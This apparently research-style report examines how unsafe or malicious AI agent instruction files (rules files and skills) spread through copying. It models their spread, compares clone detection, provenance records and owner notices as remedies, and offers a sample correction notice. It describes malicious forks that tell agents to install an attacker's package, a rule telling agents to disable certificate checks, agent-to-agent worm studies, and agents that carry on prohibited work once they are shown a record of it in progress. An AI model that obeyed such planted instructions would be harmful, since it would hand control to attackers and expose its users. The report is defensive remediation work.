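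Owners may also dismiss mass messages as spam. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2021) lists mistrust among the problems in earlier campaigns, along with difficulty reaching owners and a sense that the issue is unimportant. Akhoundali's team used an established personal GitHub account, but some maintainers still thought the messages were spam.

Several website owners surveyed by Stock and colleagues objected to links from a sender they didn't know. One wrote, "Don't try to link me to an external site." It is safer to put the whole explanation in the message and to send each owner one message covering all their copies. Confirming the flaw first also avoids bothering an owner with a false alarm.

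A stronger approach is to block the unsafe item until its owner deals with it. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, studied this for vulnerable systems on a network, because ordinary notices had produced disappointing results. An agent could refuse to load a version of a skill that its maker knows to be unsafe. Pasted files would be hard to block this way because people edit them and they have no version number.

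A correction can also break a copy that somebody has adapted. For instance, the patch that rejects two dots would block a harmless file with two dots in its name, and deleting the certificate line could cut off a test server that has no valid certificate. The notice should include a safe alternative, such as giving the test server a valid certificate. As with the GitHub workflows, the original edit may not fit the copy, so the owner should review the change and run the project's tests.

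### False fixes

A message asking someone to change an instruction file could itself be an attack, and such messages can be convincing. The malicious Paperclip files, for example, described the attacker's repository as "the only supported way to install and run the project" and warned agents not to use the genuine package. An attacker could present similar text as a security correction and use a public list of unsafe copies to send it to everyone with a known flawed file.

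Owners can protect themselves in several ways:

- Find the original file without using the links in the message, and check whether its author made the same correction. This doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the original, so the owner still needs to read the change.
- Prefer a fix that only deletes text, but read what remains, because deleting a single "not" can reverse an instruction.
- Be suspicious of any correction to a text file that requires running a command or installing something.
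- Have a person review the change before an agent acts on it. An agent that handles incoming issues may treat the text of a false notice as instructions.

Senders can make this easier by keeping the correction short and explaining how to check it independently.

### A sample notice and a test of success

A notice about the invented rules file could read:

> **Unsafe instruction in your AGENTS.md**
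>
> Line 14 of your AGENTS.md tells AI agents to turn off certificate checks when calling other services. Programs that follow this advice can't tell a real server from an impostor.
>
> The same line appeared in a public rules file called web-service-rules. Its author deleted it on 3 March, as you can see in that file's history.
>
> Please delete line 14, then search your code for `verify=False` and other settings that turn off the checks. If your test server stops working, give it a valid certificate.
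>
> You don't need to open a link or run anything from me. I'll look at the file again in two weeks. Please reply if I've made a mistake.
>
> [Name, organisation and public contact details]

Success should depend on the number of repaired copies:

repair rate = copies that pass a second check / copies confirmed as unsafe

Suppose 150 of the 200 projects still have the certificate line and the sender finds contacts for 120 of them. Thirty owners delete the line, but six of them leave insecure code that the agent wrote earlier. The repair rate is 24 / 150, or 16%. Dividing the 30 deletions by the 120 notices would give 25%, but this counts the six projects with leftover insecure code as repaired and omits the 30 projects whose owners never got a notice.

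A copy passes the second check if neither it nor any other file the agent loads still contains the unsafe instruction, even in different words, and someone has corrected the resulting code. Copies found later should be added to the total. Repositories that have disappeared should be counted separately, because their forks may still exist.

A copy that passes one check may become unsafe again. Stock and colleagues counted a website as fixed only if the problem did not return in the next seven days. An instruction file also needs a later check, since a developer may restore the unsafe line by merging an old branch. If the flaw isn't urgent, the sender can also delay the notices to a randomly chosen group by two weeks to measure how many owners fix the problem without being notified.

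## Estimating the spread and comparing the three measures

Someone planning a repair needs a rough estimate of how many unsafe copies there will be and how many a search or a round of notices would remove. No study has followed an instruction file for long enough to measure these numbers directly. A small model can show which quantities matter most, though several of its inputs are guesses.

### A model of unsafe copies

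F is the number of unsafe copies, not counting the original. It depends on four quantities:

- s is the number of unsafe copies that people take from the original each month.
- β is the number of new copies that people make each month from each existing copy.
- r is retention, here the share of those second-hand copies that still contain the unsafe part.
- μ is the share of unsafe copies that their owners repair or remove each month.

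While the original is online, F changes at this monthly rate:

dF/dt = s + (βr − μ)F

After the author removes or fixes the original, s is 0. If βr is greater than μ, the number of unsafe copies keeps growing even though nobody can copy the original any more. If βr is smaller, the copies gradually disappear.

If β = 0.05, r = 0.8 and μ = 0.01, people make five new copies a month from every 100 unsafe ones, and four of the five keep the unsafe part. Owners repair or remove one of the original 100 in the same month, so the number of unsafe copies rises by three, or 3%.

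Epidemiologists express the same condition with the reproduction number R, the average number of new cases that each case causes. Here R = βr/μ, which is 4 in the example because an unsafe copy lasts 100 months on average and leads directly to 0.04 new unsafe copies a month. The copies spread on their own whenever R is above 1.

Because r applies each time someone copies a copy, the unsafe part becomes rarer along a chain. Seddik traced one skill through 12 generations of copying. With r = 0.8, a twelfth-generation copy would have a 7% chance of still containing the unsafe part.

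### A worked case

Suppose people take 40 unsafe copies a month from a rules file with the certificate line, and the author deletes the line after six months. With the values above, βr − μ is 0.03. When the author deletes the line, the number of unsafe copies is:

F = (40 / 0.03)(e^0.18 − 1) ≈ 263

A year later, with no new copies from the original, it is:

F = 263 × e^0.36 ≈ 377

One round of notices removes a share of the copies equal to (share found) × (share of those reachable) × (share of those acted on). An update based on recorded origins removes a share equal to (share with a recorded origin) × (share of those that update).

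| Action | Share removed | Unsafe copies a year after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 377 |
| Notices: 60% found, 50% reachable, 13% act | 3.9% | 362 |
| Notices: 90% found, 50% reachable, 13% act | 5.9% | 355 |
| Notices: all found, all reachable, 13% act | 13% | 328 |
| Notices: 90% found, 50% reachable, 50% act | 22.5% | 292 |
| Records: 50% have a recorded origin, 60% of these update | 30% | 264 |

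Increasing the share of unsafe copies the search finds from 60% to 90% removes only seven more copies, because so few owners act. Then raising the share of owners who act from 13% to 50% removes another 63. If the search found every copy and every owner was reached, but only 13% acted, 328 unsafe copies would remain.

At 3% growth a month, new copies would also offset one round's 5.9% reduction in about two months. Repeating the round every two months would hold the number steady only if each round worked as well as the first, which is unlikely because the remaining owners have already ignored a message.

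How long the original stays online matters much more. If the author deletes the line after two years instead of six months, about 1,406 unsafe copies already exist on that day. Delays were even longer in the Stack Overflow cases that Jallow and colleagues reconstructed, mostly because people were slow to notice the problem. On average, a security comment appeared almost four years after the code and the fix took another ten months, although half the fixes came within 20 days of the comment.

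### Which values have evidence behind them

Some values in the worked case are close to published measurements, but none of those measurements comes from tracking copies of an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file.

| Quantity | Value used | Nearest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Copies from the original (s) | 40 a month | None |
| Copying from copies (β) | 0.05 | About 0.015 to 0.02, for files of all kinds |
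| Retention (r) | 0.8 | None for each act of copying an instruction file |
| Repair or removal (μ) | 0.01 | About 0.013 to 0.026, for vulnerable source files |
| Share found | 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.93 and 0.88, in tests on pairs of skills |
| Share reachable | 0.5 | None for instruction files |
| Share acting | 0.13 or 0.5 | 0.10 to 0.14 in two campaigns, 0.77 in another |
| Share with a recorded origin | 0.5 | 0.04, for copied files of all kinds |
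| Share updating from a record | 0.6 | None |

The estimate of β comes from *Beyond Dependencies*, which counted nearly 24 billion copies of 15.7 billion distinct file versions. The average version therefore spread from one project to about 2.5. If the files were four to five years old on average and spread at a steady rate, each copy led to between 0.015 and 0.02 new copies a month.

This estimate is crude. The count combines each project with its forks and includes only exact copies, so it misses much of the copying. It also includes files that match by chance. A study by He and colleagues used similar data and attributed 29% of apparent copying events to coincidence, such as two projects using the same file generator. The average is also a poor guide to any one file, since only 6.9% of the versions had been copied at all.

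He and colleagues found that owners repaired 47% to 84% of copies, with a median delay of 21 months. If half of the repairs happen within 21 months, owners repair 23.5% to 42% of all copies in that time, so the monthly repair rate μ is about 1.3% to 2.6%. Other evidence points to a lower rate. For example, Reid, Rahkema and Walden found that 94% of vulnerable copies were unchanged.

These ranges are wide enough to change the direction of the forecast:

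| β | μ | R | Copies after six months | Copies a year after the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 4.0 | 263 | 377 |
| 0.05 | 0.026 | 1.5 | 250 | 296 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.6 | 244 | 263 |
| 0.02 | 0.026 | 0.6 | 233 | 207 |

Retention is 0.8 in every row. The number of copies after six months barely changes between rows, because most of them come straight from the original. Unsafe copies remain a year after the author's correction in all four cases, but their number ranges from 207 to 377, so whether they multiply on their own is an open question.

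Retention (r) is the hardest quantity to estimate. SkillReuse found the starting skill's risky pattern in 16% of clone links, but many of the linked skills may never have had the pattern. Using 0.16 for r would lower the forecast from 377 to 233 and make the problem appear to be shrinking without intervention. Forks offer a rough comparison. Lefeuvre and colleagues discarded 43% of their fork-vulnerability pairs because the fork no longer had every file that the fix had changed. That figure reflects years of separate development rather than one act of copying, so it isn't a value for r either.

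The 0.13 for owners who act is the response rate in Verdi and colleagues' campaign, based on the lower of their paper's two totals for issues sent. Owners who reply don't always make the repair. Lefeuvre and colleagues wrote to the maintainers of forks with 127 apparent vulnerabilities and had received 13 replies when they published, mostly from maintainers who accepted that their fork was vulnerable but didn't have the resources to fix it. The 0.13 therefore probably overstates the repair rate in Verdi and colleagues' campaign, although it is close to the repair rates for the libpng flaw (10%) and the path-traversal flaw (14%).

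Half of owners acting is optimistic for a mass campaign but possible for well-maintained projects, as the 77% in Jallow and colleagues' campaign shows.

Setting the share found at 0.9 is also optimistic. SkillReuse recognised 93% of the clones in its main test, but a search has to obtain the files first. For *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, the later paper on SkillReuse, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) could download only 79% of the skills listed on the SkillsMP site. The rest were in deleted or private repositories. Some no longer exist, but others may still be in use where the search can't reach them.

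The assumption about recorded origins is furthest from the evidence. He et al. examined 690,500 copying events and found a usable pointer to the source in 4.25% of them, and 1.97% also identified a version. For configuration files, the shares were 3.7% and 1.3%. These are lower bounds because the detector read only part of each record. If 4.25% of the copies had a recorded origin and 60% of those updated, 367 unsafe copies would remain instead of 264. Reaching 264 would require installers that record the origin automatically, as `gh skill` does, to become the usual way of copying.

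### How published models treat copying with changes

Other researchers have modelled things that change as they spread, although none of the four papers below is about copied instruction files.

*Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) studied posts that people copied on Facebook between 2009 and 2011. Facebook had no share button for such posts at the time, so people pasted the text by hand, much as developers paste rules files. The data cover thousands of posts and more than 460 million copies.

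The researchers explained the pattern with a Yule process, in which every existing copy has the same chance of producing a new one in a given period, and a fixed share of new copies contain a change. That share was 11% for one widely copied post about health care. Across the posts they studied, the share with changes stayed about the same over time, and people altered popular versions as often as obscure ones. This gives some support for treating β and r as constant.

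The position of text also affects whether it survives copying. Adamic and colleagues took the most popular version of each post and checked how many other versions kept each four-word phrase. Phrases in the middle survived in 70% of versions, compared with 59% for the first phrase and 50% for the last. An unsafe line in the middle of a rules file may likewise survive better than one at the end. These are percentages of distinct versions rather than of copies, so they can't be used as values for r.

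When copies rarely change, a Yule process produces a few versions that account for most of the copies, so searching for the hashes of those versions would find most copies. Skills don't seem to follow this pattern. Zhu and colleagues compared pairs of skills with the same name and found that only 3% were identical, though some of these skills may have separate origins. Developers probably also have more reason to adapt a skill than Facebook users had to edit a post.

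The Yule process assumes that versions are never repaired and that all versions spread equally well. *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (Eletreby, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) drops the second assumption. In its model, a disease or a piece of information has two or more variants, each with its own chance of passing from one person to the next. After each transfer, the variant may turn into another one. For instruction files, this would be like a developer adapting an obscure unsafe skill for a more popular agent, where many more people then copy it.

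Compared with a model that allows change, simpler models in which nothing changes usually predicted the conditions for an epidemic and its final size well, but not the probability that one would start. If the same is true of instruction files, a simple equation may be adequate for a file that already has hundreds of copies. It would be much less useful for predicting whether a newly published unsafe file will catch on.

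*AgentWorm* (2026) projects how an attack might spread among 40,000 OpenClaw installations, with each agent in contact with five others per cycle. Cleaned agents can be infected again. Even if people cleaned half of the infected agents in every cycle, the projected infection rate would settle at 37% to 58%. The equation for F, by contrast, has no term for repaired copies that become unsafe again. It also has no upper limit, so it would overstate growth once most of the interested projects already had the file.

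These equations all depend on averages, but real spread is often very uneven. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how many other agents each affected agent passed an attack to. Early in the test runs, the average was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the language model, but a few agents did most of the spreading, including one that affected 19 others. Each average comes from only 19 to 30 early cases, so it is uncertain.

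Zhu and colleagues found that ten authors had published 25% of the skills they analysed, and that accounts that republish other people's skills were an important source of near-identical copies. Some repairs could therefore be far more valuable than others.

Suppose ten popular collections account for half of all copying from copies in the worked case. If their owners correct them on the day the author deletes the line, and nobody else does anything, about 288 unsafe copies will remain after a year, compared with 355 for the average round of notices. The assumption about the ten collections is invented, but the comparison is a good reason to contact the owners of large collections first and spend more time on them.

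### Where the comparison with copied code holds and fails

Copied instruction files and copied source code have the same basic problem, and Madatha's finding that most agent configuration files have never been revised is consistent with this. Evidence about copied code is therefore a reasonable guide to whether corrections reach copied instruction files on their own, but a weaker guide to how many unsafe copies exist and how much harm they cause.

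One reason is that an instruction can keep its meaning even when it is completely reworded. Rewritten code can keep a flaw too, but an ordinary developer is more likely to reword a paragraph of advice, or have a model do it, than to rewrite code. Suppose 80% of second-hand copies keep the certificate line word for word and another 10% express it differently. Retention is then 0.9 counting all wordings, and about 406 unsafe copies exist one year after the deletion. A search for the original wording can find at most 377 of them. The other 30 or so would also be the hardest to recognise by hand.

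An agent might not follow an unsafe instruction, whereas a vulnerable function behaves the same way each time the program runs it. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) distinguish between exposing an agent to an unsafe plan and the agent adopting it. They tested four set-ups on 20 tasks. On ordinary tasks, the agents carried out a prohibited action in at most 5% of cases. When the researchers inserted a record of unsafe work already in progress and told the agent to continue, the share rose to between 40% and 95%.

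The inserted record also increased harm by 5 to 45 percentage points compared with a direct request for the same prohibited result. An agent may therefore be more likely to accept an unsafe step that looks like established practice. A line in a project's rules file looks somewhat like established practice, but Wu and colleagues tested work in progress, not instruction files, so their percentages don't apply to rules files.

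To estimate harm, someone would need to multiply F by the share of copies that an agent loads and follows. That share could change suddenly. A new model version might start refusing an instruction, or start following one that earlier versions did not follow, and this would affect every copy at once without anyone editing a file.

Instruction files are also too young for some of these measurements. The median repair in He and colleagues' study took 21 months, while half of the agent files in Madatha's sample were no more than four months old. Nobody can yet know what share of unsafe instruction files people will repair within two years.

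The number of skills is also growing much faster than the worked case assumes. According to Zhu and colleagues, the SkillsMP catalogue grew fourfold in six months, or about 26% a month. Some of that growth is new skills rather than copies, and that pace can't last long. Still, a β based on two decades of ordinary open-source files could be much too low for a popular skill in 2026.

Finally, attackers add copies on purpose. Removing their original doesn't reduce s to 0 if they publish another the next day. If an attacker adds 20 new copies every month after the removal in the worked case, there are about 666 unsafe copies after a year instead of 377.

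Fewer unsafe copies accumulate where someone removes them quickly. Within 30 days, registries removed 94% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues reported. At that speed, an attacker who adds 20 a month would have about seven listed at any time. This estimate covers only reported listings, not installed copies.

### Clone detection, provenance and notification in three cases

How useful each of the three measures is depends on who has the copy and whether that person wants it fixed.

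| Case | Clone detection | Provenance | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental flaw in a public file | Finds most public copies, including those without a record | Helps if an installer recorded the source and checks it | Necessary for most copies, but few owners act |
| Malicious fork | Useful if the search looks for the payload | Attackers can forge it, but a user's installation record can show exposure | Goes to the hosting site and the users, not the attacker |
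| Private copy | Only the owner can run it | Lets the owner search by source or version | Only public announcements or warnings through the software |

When a pasted rules file has an accidental flaw, clone detection has to come first because there is usually no other way to trace the copies. But the worked case suggests that, after a reasonably thorough search, more effort should go into getting owners to act. A short, easily checked correction, a reminder, and personal contact with the maintainers of large collections are likely to achieve more than finding the last tenth of the copies.

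A record of the source isn't enough to keep a copy up to date, as the credited Stack Overflow snippets showed. In a study by He and colleagues, copies with a recorded origin were only very slightly fresher than the rest. Copies added through a pull request were much fresher, with material that was typically two days old, compared with 175 days for other copies. Review may be part of the reason, but projects that use pull requests probably also have more active maintainers.

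A working connection to the original seems to help copies get fixed more than a note about the original does. Among the vulnerable copies that He and colleagues traced, 71% of those in forks and synchronised projects later received the exact fixed file, compared with 44% of copies of outside libraries placed inside a project. When any later edit to the vulnerable file counted as a repair, the figures were 86% and 83%. The connection may not explain the whole difference, because people who maintain a fork may be more committed to following the original.

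He and colleagues recommend an automatic check that records where a copied file came from, run before a commit or at a pull request. The check could also cover rules files, which skill installers don't cover.

Collections add another delay even if their owners respond quickly. The mapping library GDAL contains a copy of the image-reading library LibTIFF. GDAL's developers applied a LibTIFF security fix within three days, but the fix took at least 61 days to reach the 20,768 repositories that depend on GDAL. Someone who repairs a large collection of instruction files should ask its owner to tell users about the fix, because those users have their own copies.

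When a fork is malicious, a general similarity search can point to the wrong files. Zhu and colleagues identified 22 skills with the ClawHavoc payload, from three publisher accounts. The skills most similar to these had similarity scores of 0.94 to 0.96, but most of them were legitimate and did not contain the payload. A registry that removed everything above 0.9 would mainly have removed legitimate skills that the attacker had copied. Searching for the payload itself avoids this.

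Fork records are useful for a campaign such as TrojanPony, but one site's records aren't complete. Lefeuvre and colleagues looked for shared commits and found related repositories on 312 hosting sites, although 97% of the repositories were on GitHub. This method can also find a copy that someone uploaded separately, as long as its commit history is intact. It would miss a copy like the Paperclip imitation if the attacker had committed all the files afresh.

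Provenance can help the victims, although it doesn't prove safety here. If a lock file lists the attacker's repository, an organisation can find the affected machines without comparing any text, and warn their users when it reports the repository to the hosting site.

Outsiders can't search private repositories or laptops, so copies kept there lower the share found no matter how good the detector is. If a quarter of the copies in the worked case are private and a search finds 90% of the public ones, the overall share found is 67.5%. One round of notices then leaves about 360 unsafe copies instead of 355. The difference is small only because so few owners act. If half of them acted, 313 unsafe copies would remain instead of 292.

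The author or a registry can help private owners by publishing what they need to search for themselves:

- the hashes of every unsafe version
- the unsafe passage and any known rewordings
- the dates on which the unsafe versions were available
- a safe replacement

An organisation with installation records can check them against the hashes in minutes. Without records, it has to search the text of its instruction files, but unlike an outsider, it can search all its repositories and machines. It can also correct its internal templates so that new projects don't start with the unsafe line.

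The remaining problem is that the owner has to see the announcement. For skills, the most direct solution would be for the installer or the agent to download a list of unsafe hashes and check files against it locally, so the user's files stay private. This would work only for exact copies, but an installer that had recorded the source could also warn about edited ones. No comparable channel currently exists for a rules file that somebody pasted and then changed, so its owner would have to come across the announcement or notice the unsafe line.
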